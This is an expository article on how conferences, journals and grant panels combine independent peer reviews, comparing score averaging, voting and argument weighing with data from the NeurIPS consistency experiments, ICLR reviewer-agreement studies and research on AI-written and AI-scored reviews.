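# Combining independent peer reviews into one decision: averaging scores, voting and weighing arguments

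## From several reviews to one decision

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Usually several experts read the same paper separately and each writes a review. Someone then has to turn those reviews into a single yes or no. Any procedure for doing this is an aggregation rule, whether it is a formula or just one senior person's way of reading the reviews. The three common kinds are averaging the scores, counting the votes and weighing the reasons the reviewers give.

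Much of the research on these rules comes from machine learning, which publishes its main results at conferences more than in journals. At ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, and the organisers accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions. No small committee can read all of that and decide by discussion, so the decisions depend heavily on how the reviews are combined.

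### What goes in, who handles it, what comes out

*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process at conferences. Two to four programme chairs run the process and recruit the reviewers. Each paper goes to three to five reviewers, and each reviewer takes three to six papers. An area chair, a more senior researcher, then reads the reviews of some 10 to 20 papers and recommends a decision on each. Large conferences add senior area chairs, who compare decisions across area chairs, and the programme chairs make the final decisions. Area chairs can have much more experience than reviewers. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, requires its reviewers to have the experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two publications, while an area chair must be at least the equivalent of a junior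 professor.

A review contains both scores and written comments. On ICML's 2026 review form, reviewers describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses, then rate its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and state their confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics. No formula links these entries. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) points out that conferences have no standard way to get from criteria to a reviewer's recommendation, or from recommendations to a decision.

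They instead give the area chair advice, most of which plays down scores. ICML wants recommendations to rest on the content of the reviews and not just on average scores, and it wants "extra solid" reasoning from a chair who goes against the reviewers' consensus. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, tells chairs not to focus too much on scores, and to judge a review's quality for themselves because stated confidence "may be more a measure of personality". The robotics conference CoRL, by contrast, says in its *instruction for reviewers* that the area chair uses stated confidence to decide how to weigh a review. According to *How to be a good meta-reviewer?*, a tutorial for ICML 2022, the conference dropped scores altogether that year and reviewers gave only a verbal weighing, though ICML has since brought scores back.

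So these conferences officially decide by weighing reasons, but the results still follow the scores fairly well. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that accepted papers were generally consistent with the reviewers' impressions, with exceptions in both directions.

Each paper is either accepted or rejected, and only a minority are accepted. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.52%. The score or rank that separates the two groups is called the acceptance line. The 2025 chairs say that venue space played a negligible role in setting it and that they ended comfortably below capacity. The acceptance rate was about the same as in earlier years, which suggests that inherited expectations strongly influence where the line falls.

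Journals can delay a decision more easily than conferences can. The Nature Portfolio journals typically use two or three reviewers and several rounds of revision, and *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* describes editors weighing the arguments of reviewers and authors at each round. A journal editor who is unsure about a proof can send the paper back and ask the authors about it. A conference with a fixed date mostly can't, though some are trying. FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, added a revise-and-resubmit step for its 985 submissions.

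Grant panels come closer to pure averaging. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), at least three assigned reviewers write critiques of each application and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then generally discusses the better-scoring half of the applications, and afterwards every voting member scores each one, including members who were not assigned to it. Each member decides how to weigh the separate criteria. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, from the NIH institute NIAID, members score privately, and NIH takes the mean, rounds it to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so 1.34 becomes 13. NIH staff and leadership make the funding decisions, and they also consider their own priorities. In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), NIH proposed to keep computing the mean but stop reporting it. Applicants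 and staff would see only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". One reason NIH gave is that scores are estimates and distinguish imperfectly between applications.

### One paper under three rules

Suppose three reviewers read a paper whose main result is a theorem. Two give it 7 out of 10. The third gives it 3 and writes that the main proof has a flaw. The conference accepts papers with a mean score of 6 or more. On the ten-point scale that NeurIPS used in 2014, reproduced in Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, 7 meant "Good paper, accept", 6 meant marginally above the threshold, and 3 meant a clear rejection.

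Averaging takes the mean of the overall scores and accepts the papers with the highest means. Here the mean is (7 + 7 + 3) / 3 = 5.67, so the paper is rejected. Majority voting counts each review as an accept or a reject and follows the larger number. That gives two accepts and one reject, so the paper is accepted.

The averaging result depends on how severely one person uses the scale. If the third reviewer had given a 4, which was still a rejection on the 2014 scale, the mean would have been exactly 6 and the paper would have passed. Reviewers differ in severity, so one reviewer's 6 can be another's 4, a problem known as miscalibration. A vote avoids this problem but discards all information about how strongly each reviewer favors or opposes the paper, so the outcome would be the same whether the third reviewer gave a 1 or a 4.

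Neither averaging scores nor voting uses the content of a reviewer's objection. If the objection were "the introduction is too long" instead of "the main proof has a flaw", but the scores stayed the same, neither result would change.

Argument-based combination means deciding from the reasons in the reviews and how they support or attack one another. For this paper, the area chair has to find out whether the flaw is real. If it is, and it invalidates the theorem, the two 7s count for little. NeurIPS makes correctness the primary criterion for theory papers but does not expect reviewers to verify every line, so two competent reviewers could give a 7 without checking the broken step closely. If the third reviewer misread the proof, the 3 loses its main justification and the remaining opinion is favourable. If the flaw is real but the authors can repair it, the chair must decide how much it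 weighs against the paper's merits. Some researchers weigh arguments with a formula on an argument graph, in which arguments have starting weights and support or attack one another, but in practice the chair weighs them by reading.

For 2026, NeurIPS is trying to move that reading earlier. *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a pilot in which area chairs tell authors which concerns are critical, such as a potentially incorrect proof, before the authors reply to the reviews.

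The third rule takes a lot of work, because somebody competent has to check the proof. It is also risky, because an area chair with 15 other papers can make a mistake, and that one error then decides the matter instead of three people's scores. NeurIPS faced a similar situation in 2025. Some area chairs raised serious problems that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected papers with high ratings as a result. Senior area chairs had to look over the evidence first, but the authors got no chance to answer objections that arose so late, and some of them complained.

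### What "better" can mean

Someone can in principle check a broken proof, but most of what reviewers judge is harder to verify. Wang and colleagues took ten criteria from 13 sets of reviewing guidelines and asked how far anyone could establish the truth about each at the time of the decision. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. Five criteria, including soundness, could be checked to a limited extent, and the other four, including novelty and significance, had no reliable truth to check against. Because nobody observes a paper's true quality, anyone comparing aggregation rules needs a substitute measure of it. Researchers have used four such measures, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

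One way to check a review process is to rerun it and see whether the same papers get in. NeurIPS did this in 2014, when its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 170 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on a quarter of them. A rerun measures how much decisions depend on chance, without anyone having to judge which papers are good. For the same reason, it can't show that the decisions are right. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would match perfectly but be worthless. The paper adds that if errors are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be preferable, because a consistent error shuts out the same kind of paper every time.

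Another standard is agreement with the average score of a large panel. A small panel's reviews serve as an estimate of that average, so the better rule gets closer to it from three reviews. This standard tests how well a rule limits the effect of chance, but it fails when most reviewers would miss the same thing. If nine out of ten reviewers would give the example paper a 7 and only one would spot the flaw and give it a 3, the large panel's mean is 6.6, and by this standard rejecting the paper is a mistake.

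In practice, an average score often comes from only a few reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares AI reviewing methods, using the mean score of between two and seven reviewers as the truth. Using the median or the mode instead did not change the order of the methods. Judged against the same means, the method that ranked papers best barely beat chance once a fixed threshold turned its scores into accept or reject decisions. Its kappa was 0.03 to 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attributed this to where the scores fell relative to the threshold.

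The easiest way to judge a rule for combining reviews is to check how often it agrees with the actual decisions, since conferences produce thousands of them a year. This measures how well the rule imitates area chairs. As a test of quality it is nearly circular, because the area chairs saw the scores before they decided. Any rule built on the scores will look good, and a rule that correctly caught what the chairs missed would score lower for doing so.

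Later outcomes are the last of the four, and the only one that brings in information from outside the review process. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That may be right, but accepted papers have a narrower spread of scores than all submissions, which by itself weakens a correlation. Citations also measure attention, and a wrong paper can attract a lot of it. Replication, where other researchers repeat a study to see whether the result holds, is a closer measure of correctness. But few papers are ever replicated,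 and a successful replication doesn't show that the result was worth having.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building a test with known answers. In *PeerReview4All* (2018), a study of how to assign reviewers to papers, they recruited 80 online workers to play the reviewers and used 60 national flags as the papers, because with real conference data they had no true ranking to compare against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) they planted errors in real scientific papers and counted how many the AI reviewers caught. Such tests can establish who was right, but only about flags or planted errors. (To settle whether a review had caught an error, the second study took a majority vote of three AI judges, who were unanimous 93.5% of the time.)

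### Why reviewers write before they talk

All three kinds of rules start from reviews that people wrote without seeing each other's. At ICML in 2026, reviews were due on March 12 and reviewers could begin discussing papers with the area chair on March 31. CoRL tells its reviewers to form their own assessment before doing anything else.

Reviewers write their reports separately mainly because three separate readings give three chances to notice a flaw in a proof. If the second and third reviewers start from the first one's report, the conference may end up with one opinion written out three times. Averaging and voting rely on one reviewer's error offsetting another's, but copied errors all point the same way. Writing separately prevents this copying, though reviewers with the same training can still make the same mistake independently. Reviewers may also influence each other during the discussion.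 Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, ran an experiment at ICML 2020 to test whether the first person to speak has an outsized influence on the outcome, even when the others arrive with their own opinions.

Reviewers can also change their scores for reasons unrelated to the paper. The NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Without the original scores, nobody could tell these increases from real changes of mind.

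ICLR 2026 had to fall back on its original scores after someone exploited a weakness in the reviewing software midway through the discussion period and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. There were reports of threats, harassment, attempted collusion and reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored every score to its value before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and gave each paper to a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. Acceptances then followed the reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. The organisers took this as a sign that the approach had worked, though it shows only that the new chairs made decisions much as their predecessors had.

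## How much independent reviewers disagree

The 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers, is one of the most direct measurements of how much a decision depends on the choice of reviewers. NeurIPS repeated it on a larger scale in 2021. Both times, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

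### The two NeurIPS experiments

For the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence divided the reviewers into two groups at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both groups covered the necessary fields. They sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to both groups. Four of these papers dropped out, which left 166.

| 2014 | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
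| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, which was roughly what people expected. The two chairs had guessed 25% and 20% beforehand, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. People were surprised, however, that Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 had accepted.

The same 43 disputed papers account for both the split on a quarter of the papers and the change in half of the accepted list, though the first figure sounds much milder. If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*, about half of the disputed papers are on each committee's list, so the other committee would reject a share *d* / (2*a*) of that list. In 2014 that was 0.259 / (2 × 0.262), or 49%. With the same rate of disagreement, a conference that accepted half of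 its submissions would lose only about a quarter of its list in a rerun, because the list would be longer.

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the larger experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021. They picked a tenth of the submissions at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment. When the reviews went out to authors, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration. In the table, an oral is a paper chosen for a talk, a spotlight is the next distinction down, and most accepted papers appear only as posters.

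| 2021: the two committees' decisions on a paper | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Poster and poster | 74 |
| Poster and spotlight | 16 |
| Poster and oral | 6 |
| Spotlight and spotlight | 3 |
| Poster and reject | 177 |
| Spotlight and reject | 26 |
| Reject and reject | 462 |
| None, because the authors withdrew the paper | 118 |

Both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they split on 203, or 23.0%. Each accepted 22.7% on average, so 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other (0.230 / (2 × 0.227)). In 2014, 50.6% was the share that the other committee also accepted, so the two figures are easy to confuse. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.

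Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed on 23%, about a third less than the random ones would. This is clearly better than chance, but still closer to the random rate than to zero. In 2014 the improvement over chance was 31%. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the results show no sign that this made decisions more random. The experiments could have missed a moderate change, though, because the 2014 estimate of how many of one committee's accepted papers the other would reject is based on about 40 papers and has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

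NeurIPS's decisions would have been more arbitrary if it had accepted fewer papers. If it had accepted only the orals and spotlights, the two 2021 committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. If it had instead accepted every rejected paper that an area chair had marked as a possible accept, as well as the papers it did accept, the acceptance rate would have risen to 34.4% and a rerun would have changed 42.7% of the list. A lottery also repeats more of its list at that rate, so a rerun by committee would still have changed about a third less of the list than a rerun by lottery.

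After the decisions, the chairs showed the area chairs of the 203 split papers what the other committee had written and asked them why the decisions differed. They got answers about 99 papers, nearly all of which fell into three groups. In the first, which one area chair called "noise on the decision frontier", nobody really disagreed, but one committee felt a little more generous about a borderline paper. In the second, experts differed over how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. In the third, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed.

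In 48% of the multiple-choice answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they prefer the other committee's. Respondents may have been biased toward their own decisions, but the area chairs had also marked which decisions could go either way before they knew about the experiment. If a reject and a poster that "can be bumped down" count as agreement, as do a poster and a reject that could move up, the rate of disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Borderline papers therefore explain a good part of the disagreement, but not all of it. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

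One flaw in the design is that authors knew they had two sets of reviews to answer, and some put more effort into answering those for the copy with the better scores. In 50 cases, they replied only to the reviews of that copy. Two of those 50 papers were accepted, so ignoring one set of reviews entirely can explain very little of the disagreement, although partial neglect may have added to it.

### Estimating disagreement without a second committee

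Reviewing a tenth of a conference's submissions twice adds about a tenth to the reviewing work, so nobody does it every year. But researchers can also study disagreement using the three or four reviews a paper already gets, by comparing how much reviews of the same paper differ with how much papers differ from one another.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates reviewer disagreement from ICLR's public ratings. In 2023 the variance among ratings of the same paper averaged 2.27. Mean ratings also varied between papers, but partly by chance, since even two equally good papers will get different means from four reviewers each. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves an estimated variance of 0.73 between papers. The review noise is the variance within papers divided by the variance between them, 2.27 / 0.73 = 3.1. The reviewer correlation,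 which measures how strongly two reviews of the same paper agree on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.73 / (0.73 + 2.27) = 0.24, or equivalently 1 / (1 + noise). The study's main estimate for 2023 is slightly higher, 0.27, because it allows for reviewers having to round their opinions to the few ratings on the form.

A computer simulation can use the correlation between reviewers to estimate how often two independent sets of reviews would lead to different decisions. The researcher generates papers of varying quality, draws two sets of reviews for each with the estimated noise, applies the same decision rule to both sets and counts the disagreements. "Quality" here means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common in their judgments, including any mistaken taste they all share.

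The method can go wrong if the reviewers have already influenced one another, and the 2014 data suggest how much this matters. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general severity (0.24) and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for severity, two reviews should correlate 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. They considered this consistent with the 0.55 they measured between the two committees' mean scores, but means should agree better than single reviews do. With three reviewers on each side, a correlation of 0.50 between single reviews implies 0.75 between the means, and a correlation of 0.55 between the means implies only about 0.29 between single reviews. Reviewers apparently agreed considerably more with colleagues on their own committee than with reviewers on the other one.

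### Is it getting worse?

Two papers from late 2026 seem to conflict on whether ICLR reviewing has become less consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analysed 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 and found no robust trend in how unstable decisions were. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between reviewers fell every year from 2023 to 2027, going from 0.27 to 0.19. The table's estimated disagreement rate assumes three reviewers per paper through 2020 and four from 2021, as was typical at ICLR.

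| ICLR | Huang: reviewer correlation, final scores | Huang: estimated disagreement between two committees | Arbuzov and colleagues: reviewer correlation, first-round scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.58 | 19.7% | – |
| 2018 | 0.43 | 25.1% | – |
| 2019 | 0.48 | 22.8% | – |
| 2020 | 0.44 | 22.8% | – |
| 2021 | 0.38 | 21.6% | – |
| 2022 | 0.47 | 22.4% | – |
| 2023 | 0.43 | 23.3% | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 0.41 | 23.8% | 0.23 |
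| 2025 | 0.43 | 24.2% | 0.22 |
| 2026 | – | – | 0.20 |
| 2027 | – | – | 0.19 |

Most of the conflict between the two papers arises because they used different scores. Huang had only final scores, which reviewers had been able to change after reading the authors' replies and each other's reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues used scores from the first round, or as close to it as the public records allow. Their noise estimate for ICLR 2023 falls from 2.73 in the week the reviews came out to 2.22 two weeks later and 1.31 at the end. They also analysed final scores, and their noise estimates for 2023 to 2025 (1.31, 1.42 and 1.34) almost exactly match Huang's, which correspond to 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34. Neither paper finds a trend in final scores.

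The other difference is how they treat withdrawn papers. By 2025, authors had withdrawn a quarter of the reviewed papers, mostly after low scores. Two committees would usually both reject such a paper, so leaving these papers out raises the estimated rate of disagreement. Huang estimates this rate only for papers that received a decision. With two reviewers per paper throughout, it rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. Including the withdrawn papers cuts the rise to 0.21 points, which Huang can't distinguish from zero. About two-thirds of the apparent increase therefore came from authors withdrawing more weak papers.

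This objection doesn't account for the first-round decline, because Arbuzov and colleagues include withdrawn papers wherever their sources have ratings for them. Leaving these papers out would have raised the noise for 2025 from 3.58 to 5.08. Their 2027 data omit papers that authors had already withdrawn, but a second archive that includes 190 of these gives a noise of 4.14 instead of 4.21, still above the 3.91 of 2026.

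First-round scores are the better evidence of how much *independent* reviewers agree, and they show a real decline at ICLR. It is still unclear whether final decisions have also become more random. Final scores can't settle this, because a committee whose members reach agreement through discussion may still disagree with another committee. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn. Agreement within committees could explain the gap, but so could unpredictable area chairs, because adding randomness to their simulated decisions raised the estimate to 25.7%. The test also can't rule out much noisier reviewers, since a reviewer correlation of 0.2 would fit the NeurIPS result too. Finding out whether decisions have become more random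 would take another experiment in which two committees review the same papers, because NeurIPS 2021 took place before first-round agreement began to fall.

The decline reflects smaller differences between papers' scores, not more careless reviewing. From 2023 to 2025, when ICLR kept the same form and rating scale, the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among reviews of the same paper fell only from 2.27 to 2.05. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, dropped from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, and more papers scored near the acceptance line. The new submissions may have been more alike, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high ratings, but we can't tell which from the scores. Either way, an ordinary difference of opinion now decides the outcome for more papers.

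Arbuzov and colleagues estimate what share of accepted papers would be accepted again if a conference that took the top 32% by first-round mean score reran its reviewing. The share would be 56% with 2023's reviews and 47% with 2027's, compared with 32% for a lottery. Most of the drop in the last year came from ICLR's coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper, and only a little from the rise in noise.

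### Journals and grant applications

Disagreement on this scale also occurs outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), still the main summary for journals, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. It found a mean reliability of 0.34, which is roughly comparable to a correlation between reviewers. Among studies that reported kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance, the mean was 0.17. Neither the discipline nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference.

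Even 0.34 is probably too high. Larger studies reported less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found high agreement. Giving large studies more weight yields a mean of 0.23, close to the first-round figures for ICLR.

Grant reviewers do no better. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

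But NIH had funded every one of those applications, some immediately and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Including only successful applications lowers the correlation between reviewers' scores. Suppose that scores have a variance of 2.27 among reviews of the same application and 0.73 between applications, as at ICLR 2023. The correlation is then 0.73 / 3.00, or 0.24. If only strong applications are included and the variance between them is 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.05 / 2.32, or 0.02, even though reviewers disagree about each application as much as before.

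Statisticians call this range restriction. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined it for grant review in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021). As Arbuzov and colleagues summarise their result, an estimate from proposals restricted in quality will likely be zero under many scenarios and should not be taken as proof that the review was arbitrary. The experiment by Pier and colleagues therefore shows that reviewers can't reliably rank good applications against each other, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell good ones from bad ones. Ranking good applications is still the ability that matters to a funder that can afford only a few of many good ones.

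A newer study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by covering whole pools of applicants. It collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability. These results are typical. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found a single-review reliability of 0.26 across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. A literature review, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cites 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for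 the sciences.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports very high agreement among experts who judged proposals for a European Union fellowship programme, even before they met to discuss them. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. That is plausible because the study used a different measure of agreement, based on how far each score lay from the proposal's average. If nearly all proposals are good and get similar scores, agreement looks high by this measure even if reviewers cannot rank them reliably. For example, of the four funders in the Norwegian data, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers' scores but also the lowest reliability, because scores hardly varied between applications.

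Reviewers also agree more often on decisions about weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the best. Similarly, a second NeurIPS committee confirmed about 85% of rejections and half of acceptances. Part of the gap arises because, when few applications pass, most of those that do are near the cutoff, where a small difference in score is enough for a disagreement. In the funding study, reviewers' scores were actually further apart for the poorer applications.

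### What averaging can and can't remove

Whether averaging helps depends on why reviewers disagree, which can't be determined from a low correlation alone. Some disagreement is chance. The same reviewer might give a paper a 6 on one day and a 5 on another. Averaging reduces this kind of error well. If the errors are independent, the error variance of the mean of three reviews is a third of that of one review, and more reviewers reduce it further.

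Differing scales are harder to fix. Reviewers in the NIH experiment were consistent in their own scoring, but Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that they differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Averaging reduces a severe reviewer's effect but doesn't remove it, because papers get different reviewers and some get two severe ones. If every reviewer scores every paper, differences in general severity cancel out in the ranking. Otherwise someone has to estimate each reviewer's severity and correct for it.

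How much it would help to correct for reviewers' severity depends on the data. Differences in reviewers' general severity made up 9% of the variance in scores at NeurIPS in 2014. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing all such differences would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites an analysis of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions. These findings can all be true, because a small shift in scores can change many decisions if many applications are close to the funding cutoff.

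Reviewers may also agree on what a paper contains but disagree about what matters most, such as novelty or rigour. Better information won't necessarily resolve this. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time, though they presumably knew the papers better than any reviewer. Averaging scores makes the result depend less on the tastes of the particular reviewers a paper gets. With enough reviewers, though, the mean approaches the average taste of the reviewer pool. That average doesn't establish how much novelty should count, and possibly nobody at the conference chose it or would defend it.

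Reviewers also notice different things. At NeurIPS 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Expertise may increase this kind of disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found that specialists' scores differed by about 15% more. They suggest that experts see more issues on which informed people can reasonably differ.

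Averaging is badly suited to this last source of disagreement, because adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone notices a flaw but gives that person less influence on the average. If each reviewer has a one in ten chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a proof, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 27% with three reviewers and 65% with ten. But in the earlier example of the broken proof, a single 3 was enough to get the paper rejected when averaged with two 7s, and would not have been enough with nine.

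## Averaging the scores

Averaging helps because reviewers' errors partly cancel, and a short calculation shows how far. Treat each score as the paper's quality plus an error, where quality again means whatever independent reviewers of the paper have in common. Measure the scores in units that give them a variance of 1. If two reviews of the same paper correlate at *r*, quality accounts for a variance of *r* and error for the other 1 − *r*. The mean of *k* reviews contains the same quality, but if the errors are independent, their variance falls to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The share of the mean's variance that comes from quality is therefore

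*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Statisticians call this share the reliability of the mean. It is also the expected correlation between the mean scores of two separate panels of *k* reviewers.

For the first round of ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues put *r* at 0.19. The average of three such reviews has a reliability of about 0.41, and the average of four has about 0.48. Reaching 0.8 takes about 17 reviews. Each extra review adds less than the one before, with the fourth adding 0.07 and the seventeenth 0.01.

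A reliability of 0.41 allows many mistakes. In a simulated conference with ICLR 2027's reviews that accepts the top 32% of papers by mean score, 41% of the accepted papers are not in the top 32% by quality. A paper in the top tenth by quality has a one in four chance of rejection. Returning to 2026's 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 33,000 more reviews, or about 50 working years, and would raise the share of accepted papers that are in the top 32% by quality from 58.5% to 60.8%.

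The number of reviews needed also depends on the papers. Xie and Lui (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Competitive Group Recommendation Systems*, modelled a conference with unbiased reviewers and concluded that three reviews per paper are enough for a mid-tier venue, while a prestigious one may need at least seven. Authors send their best work to prestigious venues, so the papers there differ less in quality and the same scoring errors matter more.

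### Errors that reviewers share

The formula assumes independent errors. If each review's error has variance *v* and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *c*, the mean of *k* reviews has error variance *v*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*). Adding reviews shrinks only the (1 − *c*)/*k* term. With *c* = 0.3, the error variance is 53% of a single review's with three reviews and 37% with ten, and it never falls below 30%.

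Shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If polished figures impress every reviewer, the reviewers agree more, *r* goes up, and the formula gives a higher reliability because it counts the shared error as quality.

Language models have made this a practical problem. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's AI-text detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated, and more than half as having at least some AI involvement. Pangram sells the detector and was testing its own product, but the figure is probably not far off. The detector mistook none of the human reviews from 2022 for fully generated ones, and NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. Reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign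 that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews, but lenient reviewers may simply use AI more.

Reviews from similar models resemble one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, score 60 ICLR papers. Their scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers on the same papers and 0.18 for pairs across all of ICLR 2026. AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15, so the higher agreement between the AI reviewers may not mean they are more reliable.

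These correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the AI reviewers' agreement reflects the judgment that human reviewers share. If two human reviews correlate at 0.18, each correlates with that shared judgment at √0.18, or 0.42. An AI review must then correlate with it at about 0.15 / 0.42, or 0.35. This accounts for 0.35², or 0.12, of the 0.49 correlation between the two models. The other 0.37 comes from something the models share with each other but not with people. Averaging more AI reviews would not remove it, so even the mean of an unlimited number of them would predict the human consensus no better than three human reviews do. The estimate is based on only 60 papers and could be well off.

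The models might be detecting something real that people miss. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores alone can't show whether they are. Suppose the scores from a panel of AI judges rise and fall together for two reasons, the quality of a text and its polish. In their model, swapping the two leaves the pattern of scores the same, so even unlimited data would not reveal which is which. To separate them, Shin and Sala rewrite texts so that only the formatting or wordiness differs, have the same judges score both versions, and give less weight to whatever changed in the scores. On Review-5K, a set of scientific papers with review scores, this cut the average error from 2.48 with plain averaging to 1.86.

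That test is hard to run on 18,000 human reviewers who use AI in their own ways. NeurIPS set up a randomised experiment for 2026 in which reviewers work on some papers without AI, some with a chatbot and little guidance, and some with a chatbot and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how each was written. The important result for averaging would be whether two assisted reviews of the same paper resemble each other more than two unassisted ones.

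### How closely decisions follow the mean

Conferences tell area chairs to look past the scores, yet the scores predict most of their decisions. Huang fitted a formula to 28,476 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025:

log-odds of acceptance = a constant for the year + 3.37 × mean score − 0.14 × standard deviation of the scores.

The formula has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.933, which means it ranks a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 93.3% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect formula would score 1.

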